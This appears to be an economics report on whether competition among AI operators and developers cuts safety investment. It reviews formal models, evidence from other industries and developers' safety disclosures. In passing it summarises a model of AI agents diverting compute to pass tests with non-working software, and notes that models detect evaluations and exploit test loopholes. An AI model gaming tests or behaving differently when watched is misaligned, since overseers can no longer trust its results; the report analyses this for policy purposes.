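The result can fail when markets are incomplete. Over-optimistic investors can push up an asset's price so far that better-informed investors choose to save less, and so own less and less of the market. According to the economist Tarek Coury, incomplete markets allow a range of beliefs to survive, including some that never converge on the truth. In another of Blume and Easley's examples from 2002, an investor with mistaken beliefs always keeps an eighth of his money in an inferior firm. The other investor correctly forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were rational, but doesn't allow for the first investor's mistakes. She takes over the market only if she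 starts with more than 99.9 per cent of the wealth.

The market for AI risk is incomplete, given the limits on insurance that Anthropic described in its filing. An investor who expects an AI accident can't buy full protection against it from one who thinks it impossible. An optimist who is wrong therefore loses no money until the accident happens, and can meanwhile keep funding careless operators.

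## When competition cuts safety spending and when it raises it

In the examples of selection, the careless operator dropped its safeguards without losing any customers. Whether a real operator could do that depends on who gets hurt when an agent goes wrong and whether the customer finds out.

A shop notices within weeks if its agent refuses refunds that the shop wants to give, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of victims of intimate images made without consent.

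Competition for customers should therefore raise spending on care that customers can see and lower spending on preventing harm to outsiders. Its effect on spending to protect card details is harder to predict, because customers value that protection but can't easily tell which operators provide it until there is a leak. The effect depends on how much a careless operator would lose if its customers found out.

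### What a reputation is worth

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm will deliver quality that buyers can't check before they pay. They assumed that no court enforces the firm's promise and that its managers place no value on honesty, so the only punishment for cheating is the loss of future sales. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next time they shop.

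Even then, a firm that sells at cost always cheats, because cheating brings a one-time profit and the future sales it loses would have earned it nothing. Buyers foresee this and won't pay more than the price of the lowest quality. A firm has a reason to be honest only if its price is far enough above cost that its future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

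The same reasoning gives a condition for an agent operator. Let m be its profit margin with safeguards and s the saving from dropping them, both as a share of sales. Let r be the yearly return its investors demand, and d the chance each year that customers find out and leave for good if the operator drops its safeguards.

With safeguards, each dollar of annual sales earns m every year, and that stream of profit is worth m/r today. Without them, it earns m + s a year until customers find out. A yearly chance d of losing everything reduces the value of future profits in the same way as adding d to the return investors demand, so the stream is worth (m + s)/(r + d). Keeping the safeguards pays if

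m/r ≥ (m + s)/(r + d)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves md ≥ rs, or

m ≥ rs/d

Put another way, the yearly saving must be no larger than the yearly chance of discovery times the value of the whole business.

The support agent's safeguards cost 5 cents per dollar of sales, so s is 0.05. If investors demand a return of 20 per cent a year, an operator with a 10 per cent margin will keep its safeguards when the chance of discovery is at least 10 per cent a year. With a 2 per cent margin, the chance must be at least 50 per cent. With no margin, even certain discovery isn't enough to make the operator keep them. Thin margins can therefore leave an operator with little or no reason to be honest, although they don't affect how fast a cheaper rival grows.

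The condition is also much harder to meet for rare accidents. If only an accident with a 2 per cent chance each year would expose the missing safeguards, the operator needs a margin of 50 per cent. Concern for its reputation can easily stop an operator from mishandling refunds, but it does little to prevent a disaster that may not happen for decades.

Several other things change the threshold. If only half the customers leave when they find out about cheating, the chance of discovery has to be twice as high to deter it. An owner who needs cash soon cares less about future profits, which has the same effect as a higher r. An operator whose sales rise 10 per cent a year has more to lose, so roughly half the chance of discovery is enough. But Klein and Leffler point out that a steady inflow of buyers who haven't heard about the cheating makes it more profitable, and a growing market has many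 such buyers.

The margin in this condition differs from the one in the operator's accounts because Klein and Leffler subtract only the costs that a firm would recover if it left the business. The operator in the example spent 20 cents per resolved complaint on winning each shop, and it recovers none of that if the shop leaves. Losing a shop it has already won would therefore cost it 30 cents per resolved complaint, not 10.

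In their theory, fierce competition and honesty can coexist. New firms enter until profits are ordinary, but they compete partly by spending on advertising and other things that would be worthless without a good name. An operator that has sunk a lot of money into its name can earn an ordinary return and still have plenty to lose, while one that consists of written instructions and a rented model has much less to lose.

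### Operators too poor to pay for the harm they do

Courts can punish carelessness that customers never notice or don't mind. If an operator had to pay for all the harm it caused, including harm to outsiders, it would buy any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented. But an operator can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay for all the harm it causes judgment-proof, a problem analysed by the legal economist Steven Shavell.

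Suppose an operator with $10 million in annual sales spends $500,000 a year on safeguards. The safeguards prevent an accident that would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost outsiders $100 million. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so the safeguards are worth twice what they cost. But if the operator has only $5 million in assets, it can lose no more than that in court. Dropping the safeguards would save it $500,000 a year and add $50,000 to its expected annual legal bill. The operator would need at least $50 million in assets for the threat of a lawsuit to justify the expense.

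Thin margins make the problem worse because they leave little for a court to seize. At a 2 per cent margin, this operator makes a profit of $200,000 a year and would take 250 years to save $50 million. Liability can even help careless firms grow, because a poor operator can ignore most of the cost of an accident and so charge less than a rich one that runs the same risk but has to budget for the full cost.

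Size doesn't solve the problem for the worst harms, as Anthropic's warning about catastrophes too large to insure suggests.

### When operators share a model provider

The reputation condition treats each operator as if it controlled its own safety. Most operators rent a model, so part of the work falls to a provider that may bear none of the cost of an accident. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the same language model for their chatbots. Events happen in this order:

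1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do itself.
4. The firms decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

An accident costs the travel agency money, through lost reputation or fines, but has no direct cost for the provider. The provider's safety work helps every agency, but it fits each agency's business less well than training on that agency's own data would.

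An agency whose chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The agency gains from those sales, but they only move profit from one firm to another within the industry. So each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

Suppose five agencies offer services halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency then gives its chatbot about 53 per cent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

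In the same example, this investment is about 3 per cent below the level that would maximise the sum of profits and customers' gains from the service, so it isn't necessarily too much for everyone else. That sum doesn't include direct harm to consumers from accidents. With more firms or more similar services, competition can push investment above the level that maximises it too.

More competition can also reduce safety in this model, even though it gives agencies a reason to outdo one another on safety. If the number of agencies rises from two to five and the market stays the same size, each chatbot gets about 17 per cent less safety training. Each agency sells less, so it profits less from safety training.

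The provider's safety work benefits every customer, so it has a strong reason to invest when it has many customers. But it spends the money before it negotiates fees, and then receives only a share of what each agency gains. If it can bargain for half of that gain and charges a flat subscription, it invests as if safety were worth half its real value. Fees per token weaken the incentive further, because they make the agencies use the model less. The agencies would pay for more safety if they acted together, but each bargains alone.

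As long as the agencies do some safety training themselves, they make up for whatever the provider leaves undone, so the chatbots are just as safe, but at a higher cost. If the agencies leave all the safety training to the provider, its underinvestment makes the chatbots less safe.

In an extension of the model where agencies can switch to a rival provider or an open-weight model, this competition lowers the provider's fee but doesn't change its safety investment. Agencies that actually run an open-weight model generally end up with less safety, because they don't benefit from a provider's continuing investment.

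The model covers frequent, relatively small errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, that further training steadily reduces. It excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, so the only alignment tax is the cost of the training. Under those conditions, competition among operators looks fairly benign, largely because the firm that can prevent an accident also pays for it.

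### When agents divert the work

Safety can also deteriorate without any manager deciding to cut it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that give AI agents computing capacity but can't directly control how the agents use it. Each agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a score the owner doesn't care about, such as one for software that passes a test but doesn't work. The agent can raise that score by diverting computing from useful work.

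Falling wages limit the diversion. When agents across the economy divert computing, firms have less useful computing and hire fewer people to work with it, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable, so diverting another unit gives up more profit. Because profit is part of each agent's objective, the agents divert less than they would if wages stayed the same.

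A risk that all firms share weakens this effect. In the model, diversion raises the chance of an event that destroys part of the economy's output, for instance because agents damage systems outside their own firms. This risk lowers firms' expected profits, but a test passed today still counts towards the agent's score. As the risk grows, useful work becomes less rewarding compared with the score, so agents divert more, which raises the risk further.

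These two forces can leave the same economy in very different states. One of Pinter's examples has two stable equilibria, in which agents divert about 3 per cent or about 87 per cent of computing capacity. Agents that expect little diversion elsewhere also expect their profits to be safe, so useful work is worthwhile, while agents that expect a lot of diversion expect to lose those profits and do better by pursuing the score. A third equilibrium, at 35 per cent, is unstable.

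The example uses extreme numbers, with a shared event that destroys 99 per cent of output and has a probability of about 14 per cent in the better state and 99 per cent in the worse one. To find more plausible values, Pinter asked four language models for estimates, three times each. Each of the twelve sets of central estimates gave a single equilibrium, in which agents diverted between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity and the chance of the event was at most 1.3 per cent. This is weak evidence that markets will keep diversion low, because the language models' guesses about diversion largely determined the result. Some of their pessimistic scenarios implied a much higher chance of the event, up to 83 per cent.

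Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. More verification reduces diversion. But when all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. So more verification alone doesn't always make people better off.

If all firms moved a little money from computing capacity to verification, agents would divert less and the shared risk would fall, while useful output would stay about the same. A single firm gains nothing from doing this alone, because it is too small to affect the shared risk. So in this model, competing firms spend too much on computing relative to verification.

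Pinter keeps the agents' objectives fixed, whereas Ely and Szentes, and separately Chassang, study how selection can change the objectives themselves.

### Races for a single prize

In Tsoy's market, a firm can win customers by being safer, but in a race to finish first, time spent on safety only helps rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

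A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. Against that, the cut makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. These effects balance when

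s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60 per cent risk. A larger μ makes everyone safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

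Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same values of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own capability, or if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader with a close rival can't be very cautious without risking its lead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants often chose unsafe development, even in the version with the highest risk to themselves. They did so more often when they were behind. This suggests that fear of losing weakens caution even when players bear some of the risk, though a laboratory game can't show what a company's board would do.

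Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why AI developers might go too fast. Each wants the prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's central case, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months. The prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing, but that share depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan took a 75 per cent chance, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25 per cent, the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the extra risk.

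Economists disagree about whether greater danger would slow a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. If a disaster would hurt both rivals equally whoever caused it, each faces the same loss from a disaster whether it goes first or waits, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that greater danger can stop a race between two firms if each can see immediately when the other stops. When the risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop provided its rival does too, and the race ends at a definite point.

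The outcome depends on whether stopping changes what the rival does. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will keep going. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops gives its rival a reason to stop as well. But if each firm takes too long to notice that the other has stopped, or suspects that the other never will, they may keep racing until disaster is certain. Seeing a rival's decision to stop can therefore make a race safer, even though knowing a rival's capability made it more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

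Race models don't fit the ordinary agent business well, because a company selling customer-support agents can launch six months late and still win customers, and leads among model developers have been short. Race models fit better where developers believe that the first to reach some level of AI will keep a lasting advantage.

### What a legal minimum changes

A legal safety minimum puts the same cost on every operator, but each can still save money by secretly breaking the rule. Enforcement therefore has to deter the violations that concern for reputation doesn't.

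The reputation condition shows how much enforcement that takes. An operator with a 2 per cent margin keeps its safeguards if the yearly chance of discovery is 50 per cent. A regulator could achieve this by inspecting half of all operators each year and closing down those that break the rule. If the chance of discovery is only 10 per cent, the regulator also has to impose a fine. Keeping the safeguards then pays if

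s ≤ d(m/r + fine)

with the fine measured as a share of annual sales. Here it has to be at least 40 per cent of a year's sales, or $4 million for an operator that sells $10 million a year. An operator with $5 million in assets could just pay it. One with $3 million couldn't, and Shavell's problem would return.

In Tsoy's model, which assumes perfect enforcement, a minimum standard for the finished agents never reduces investment in safety. If the standard is stricter than firms would choose themselves, it raises their investment and can raise the provider's too. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak regulation could backfire in an earlier model with one provider and one firm. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

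When a moderate standard requires the provider to do more to make its model safe, operators that do their own safety training cut back by the same amount. The standard therefore makes safety cheaper without making the agents any safer. Very strict standards of either kind can make operators give up AI or drive the provider out of business.

In Pinter's economy, a rule that only requires more verification might not help, because of its effect on wages. A charge on computing capacity can work better, but in an example with two industries, a small charge makes people better off if it applies to one industry and worse off if it applies to the other.

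A rule that binds every team is most valuable in a race, where one team's restraint achieves very little. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose two teams each have a safety level of 0.5. If one takes full precautions and the other doesn't react, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent. The chance of disaster falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent, because the less careful team now usually wins. If both take full precautions, each keeps its 50 per cent chance of winning and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

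What the rule covers matters just as much. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. Limiting the computing each developer puts into advancing AI reduces that chance to 4 per cent. Extra safety research helps, but developers that keep racing leave themselves little time to learn from it. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but under any assumptions, requiring more safety research is a different policy from slowing AI development.

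### Liability and insurance

Liability works best when the firm that pays can prevent the harm. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from operators to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability makes preventing accidents more worthwhile, but it also makes using AI less profitable, so there is less reason to invest in it. If training can prevent most of the accidents, the first effect is stronger and safety improves.

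Liability could give owners in Pinter's economy a reason to count the damage their agents do to other firms, but it wouldn't change the agents' objectives. Pinter shows that the feedback from shared risk disappears if a disaster reduces an agent's score by the same proportion as it reduces profits. The objectives developers train into agents may therefore matter as much as owners' legal liability.

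Tan calculates that liability can restore restraint in a race if the developer that causes a disaster owes damages equal to both rivals' combined losses. Sharing enough of the prize with the loser would also work, because losing would be less bad. Tan acknowledges that no court could collect damages after human extinction, but he argues that the same failures in an AI system could cause either a survivable accident or extinction, and that a developer can't know in advance which. Fear of paying for a survivable accident would therefore also deter developers from risking extinction. That seems plausible for developers rich enough to pay for a large accident, but liability wouldn't deter those that couldn't pay.

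Compulsory insurance is one answer to Shavell's problem because it makes the operator pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer that covered the $100 million accident would have to charge an operator without safeguards at least $1 million a year, or 10 cents per resolved complaint, while safeguards that prevent the accident cost 5 cents. The careless operator's total cost is now 95 cents per complaint, against 90 for the careful one, so selection favours the careful operator. This works only if the insurer can check the safeguards. If it can't, and charges everyone the same, insurance removes whatever fear of a lawsuit the operator still had, a problem known as moral hazard.

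Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect insured firms, set safety conditions, charge careless firms more and pay for research. They can also underprice risks to win business, or settle for superficial checks. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds that insurers have the most room to improve safety where accidents would be catastrophic and hurt third parties. For ordinary product failures, firms' own customers and the courts already provide much of the pressure to be careful.

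Trout recommends requiring a few large AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a member-owned mutual. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance company. A single insurer has no rivals to undercut, and members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to object when another cuts corners on safety. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires the cover.

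## What competition did to conduct in other industries

Economists have measured how firms in car testing, air travel and hospital care behaved under competitive pressure. The three industries differ in who notices bad conduct and who gets hurt by it.

### Why a decent owner might give in

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition causes. He assumed that owners value ethical behaviour and, as with most things they value, spend less on it when they get poorer. Suppose the owner of a shoe factory could earn $200,000 a year but gives up $20,000 of it by refusing to employ children. Rivals that do employ children cut their prices, and the most the owner could earn falls to $80,000. Refusing still costs $20,000, which is now a quarter of that income instead of a tenth, so the owner may start employing children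 long before the factory is in danger of closing. Unlike the managers in the reputation condition, who place no value on honesty, Shleifer's owners care about ethics, but competition still changes what they do.

The argument applies to misconduct that cuts costs. A firm that bribes an official to lower its taxes can pass the saving on to customers, which forces competitors to bribe too. If an official instead demands a bribe for a permit the firm is entitled to, this raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain.

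Shleifer thought that protests could stop Nike from using child labour, because its brand earns it more than an ordinary return, but that protests would rarely change the conduct of a firm without such profits. This supports the claim that slack affects conduct. He also doubted that consumers would eventually reward decent firms, since those firms might not survive long enough.

Shleifer nevertheless expected competition to improve conduct in the long run. He argued that competition makes societies richer, and that as societies get richer they pay more for ethical behaviour, both as consumers and through law enforcement, and their ideas of what is ethical become less tribal. He gave no measurements for this. The benefit also comes through customers and governments, so it does not help a firm that is struggling now.

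Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the pessimistic view that competition selects against costly values. In their model, intense competition doesn't change the behaviour of profitable suppliers that judge their actions by the consequences. But it may lower the standards of non-profits and of suppliers whose standards are unusually high.

### Car tests that customers want to pass

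In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state sets, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for the area and each car's model, age and mileage.

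Each additional competitor was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so that increase amounts to a little over 1 per cent of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no garage had had a competitor that close.

The details suggest cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes stored in a car's computer, and the rules make this easier to get away with on cars built before 2001. Each extra competitor added about 0.25 points to the pass rate for those cars. It made almost no difference for newer cars and none for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. New garages, which couldn't attract customers with a low price, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

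Honest garages lost business. Owners whose cars failed the test were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and garages earn far more from repairs than from tests. This is direct evidence that careful firms lose share to careless ones in a market where customers want carelessness.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. As a check, they looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. They estimate that pass rates there fell by about 0.8 points for each garage nearby, rather than rising. Competition for customers can't explain that fall, so these garages are an imperfect comparison.

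### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines with lower profits have more accidents. Using records from 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, she compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. She also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes and conditions that changed from year to year.

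An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, the estimated effect was larger and more precise. The correlation is therefore unlikely to arise only because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

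The link seemed strongest at small airlines. Rose estimated that a small airline would have between 23 and 32 per cent more accidents if its margin fell from 10 per cent to zero. She found no clear effect for the largest airlines, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely. There were so few accidents that she couldn't rule out the same effect for airlines of every size, but less serious incidents showed a similar pattern, and in that data the difference between small and large airlines was clear.

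Rose's results concern low profits, which can have causes other than competition. She found no rise in accident risk after the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978. Federal safety rules stayed in force, and better aircraft and air traffic control were reducing accidents throughout the period. So low profits could have made some airlines less safe while flying overall became safer.

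The link with profits is less clear in later studies. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, studied American airlines month by month from 1990 to 2014. A 10 per cent rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8 to 9 per cent more accidents and serious incidents, though the effect wasn't significant at other delays. Airlines also broke more workplace safety rules per inspection after fuel prices rose, which suggests that managers were cutting corners. Market concentration had no significant effect at the 5 per cent level.

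Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were far above or far below target (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). This is consistent with managers spending less on safety when a small saving would let them reach a target, but not with a simple rule that poorer airlines are more dangerous.

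Airlines with low fares aren't necessarily less safe either. According to FlightGlobal's *Study highlights superior strategy and organisation*, researchers at San Jose State University found that America's leading low-cost airlines had better safety records than its mainline or regional ones between 2000 and 2004, which they attributed to strategy and organisational culture. Five years is a short period for comparing accident rates because accidents are so rare, but the record is evidence against the idea that the cheapest firm must be the least careful.

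### Hospitals that couldn't compete on price

Until 2006, local health bodies in England bargained with hospitals over price and decided where most patients went. The government then began requiring that patients who needed hospital treatment be offered a choice of five hospitals, and it paid hospitals a fixed price for nearly every procedure. Patients could compare waiting times, and from 2007 a public website also gave death rates adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were.

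A hospital that can't cut its price has to attract patients in other ways. If the fixed price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient, the hospital has a reason to spend money on being better than its rivals.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared how results changed after a reform at hospitals with many rivals nearby and at hospitals with few. They used records from 160 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. Death rates after heart attacks were higher in areas with more competition before the reform, but lower afterwards. Patients in competitive areas also left hospital sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

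Comparing changes removes any lasting difference between hospitals, such as between city and rural ones, but not the effect of other changes that happened at the same time. In those years the government was also giving high-performing hospitals more control over their finances. Gaynor and colleagues also cite American studies of hospitals paid fixed prices. Most found that competition reduced deaths from heart attacks, but one found the opposite around Los Angeles.

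England had tried hospital competition before, in the 1990s, when hospitals and health bodies negotiated prices and had very little information about quality. Burgess, Gossage and Propper found in *Competition and Quality* that more competition in that period seemed to go with worse survival after heart attacks. Health bodies could easily compare hospitals' prices but not their death rates.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

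Competition might also make people less moral, regardless of their firm's finances. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to each design an online experiment on this question. They then randomly assigned each of 18,123 participants to one of the experiments, in either a competitive or a non-competitive version.

In one experiment, participants received 10 pence for each puzzle they said they had solved. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. The researchers measured how much participants exaggerated. In another experiment, participants moved sliders on a screen, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25 players, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

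On average, competition worsened behaviour slightly, by 0.086 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

The results varied much more between experiments than chance would explain. The spread that Huber and colleagues estimated implies that competition would improve behaviour in roughly three experiments out of ten. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence about how competition affects morals in general. Whether cheating helped a participant win didn't seem to matter much, although the study had limited power to detect such differences.

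Participants in these experiments didn't run businesses or have customers to lose, and behaving well couldn't bankrupt them. The small average effect therefore doesn't bear on the claim about market share. It does suggest that competition alone doesn't make most people behave much worse, so incentives and the survival of firms probably matter more.

### Why the results differ

The results in these industries depended in large part on whether buyers could see quality, who bore the harm and whether prices could change.

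| Case | Could buyers see quality? | Who bore the harm? | Could prices move? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests, New York | Yes, they saw whether the car passed | People who breathe the exhaust | No | More lenient tests where garages had more competitors |
| American airlines | Rarely before an accident | Passengers and crew, and partly the airline | Yes, after 1978 | More accidents after low profits, mainly at small airlines, but no rise after deregulation |
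| English hospitals, 1990s | Very little | Patients | Yes | Worse survival with more competition |
| English hospitals, from 2006 | Partly | Patients | No | Better survival with more competition |

Competition had opposite effects on the garages and the reformed hospitals, even though both had fixed prices. When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever else their customers want, which is survival for patients and a certificate for car owners.

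The two periods of hospital competition affected the same kind of patient but had opposite results. Prices became fixed and information improved at about the same time, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more.

Airline passengers want safety but can't judge it when they buy a ticket. Savage, of Northwestern University, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and this may be why. The penalty after an accident is also modest. Stamolampros cites an estimate that a crash reduces an airline's share value by about 1 per cent on average, far less than it costs society. This leaves managers free to save on safety when money is short, within the limits regulators set.

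Four cases are too few to test a three-part explanation, especially one that fits results already known. Still, the number of competitors alone would have been a poor guide to any of them.

### What carries over to agent operators

Agent operators can set their own prices, so the good results of competition among English hospitals after 2006 don't directly apply to them. Where buyers can't see quality, the English hospital market of the 1990s is a closer comparison. Paying operators per resolved complaint helps only a little, because a complaint can be counted as resolved when the shopper gives up.

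How much a buyer can see depends on the job. A shop can read its support agent's conversations, though it will probably read only a few, and it can check refunds against its own records. A company that uses a coding agent can see at once whether the program runs, but a security flaw may stay hidden until someone exploits it. The company is in much the same position as an airline passenger, but worse off in one respect, because an airline can't hide a crash, while the company may never connect a break-in with code that an agent wrote a year earlier.

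Rose's results suggest watching small operators with falling profits most closely for these hidden failures. The size of the effect she found doesn't carry over to AI agent operators, because airlines work under detailed safety rules and have their own crews on board.

The New York garages are the best guide to how competition might affect safeguards that customers dislike. A customer who wants an agent to write fake reviews, or to collect personal data without permission, will leave an operator whose agent refuses, just as car owners left garages that failed their cars. New operators may be the most willing to allow such requests. But a garage could clear a car's fault codes itself, while an operator that rents a model can't easily remove refusals that the developer trained into it. To allow these requests, the operator may have to switch to a more permissive model or adapt an open-weight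 one.

The garages resemble AI auditors even more closely than they resemble operators. A car owner chooses and pays the garage, and goes to a different one next year if the car fails. An operator that chooses and pays its own safety auditor has the same power over the auditor, so more competition among auditors could make their reports less reliable.

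## What AI developers have spent, promised and changed

If competition is selecting against safety among AI developers, they should be spending a falling share of their revenue on safety, weakening their promises, testing new models for less time, or losing customers to less careful rivals. Most operators rent their models from a handful of developers, so a change at one developer can affect thousands of agents.

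Each of these signs can also have a harmless cause. Spending may fall because a safeguard has become cheaper, as Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests did. Testing time is especially hard to interpret. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had given some testers days for work that used to take months. But developers now release models more often, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. Long tests can also miss more than they used to, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, as Bengio and colleagues found.

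### What developers disclose about safety spending

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing it devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI models used about 12 per cent.

In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. If safety work took 6 per cent of that throughout, it cost about $580 million, or 3.6 per cent of revenue. This estimate is rough because the 6 per cent comes from one week, which may not be typical, and the two figures may not cover the same computing. It also leaves out salaries and the safeguards that run while customers use the models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic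 cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training does, so the share of computing understates the share of effort.

Some of the effort goes into watching the AI agents that work inside the company. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people review the 50 or so most serious, about one in 2,000. This keeps the cost down but makes the company depend heavily on how well the software ranks the conversations.

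Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. This suggests that competition affects how computing is currently split, though Anthropic didn't say by how much.

OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. Its expanded monitoring uses computing equal to 20 per cent of the inference computing it monitors, not of its research computing. In 2023 OpenAI also promised 20 per cent of the computing it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI much more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that share. By that account, OpenAI spent less on this safety work than it had promised, but that doesn't show whether its total safety spending rose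 or fell.

No comparable figures exist for Google or Meta, and no large developer publishes a safety headcount that can be compared with another's. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether safety's share of spending is falling, which would be the most direct test of the argument.

Competition is one reason for the secrecy. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, but reserved the right to remove confidential material from the published results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states the group's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

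### Promises that depend on rivals

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will require if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023 and originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities.

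Anthropic soon added an exception to the promise. In the October 2024 version, it wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the United States government to regulate.

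The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a broader condition. Because some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer has them, Google's adoption of its own rules "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

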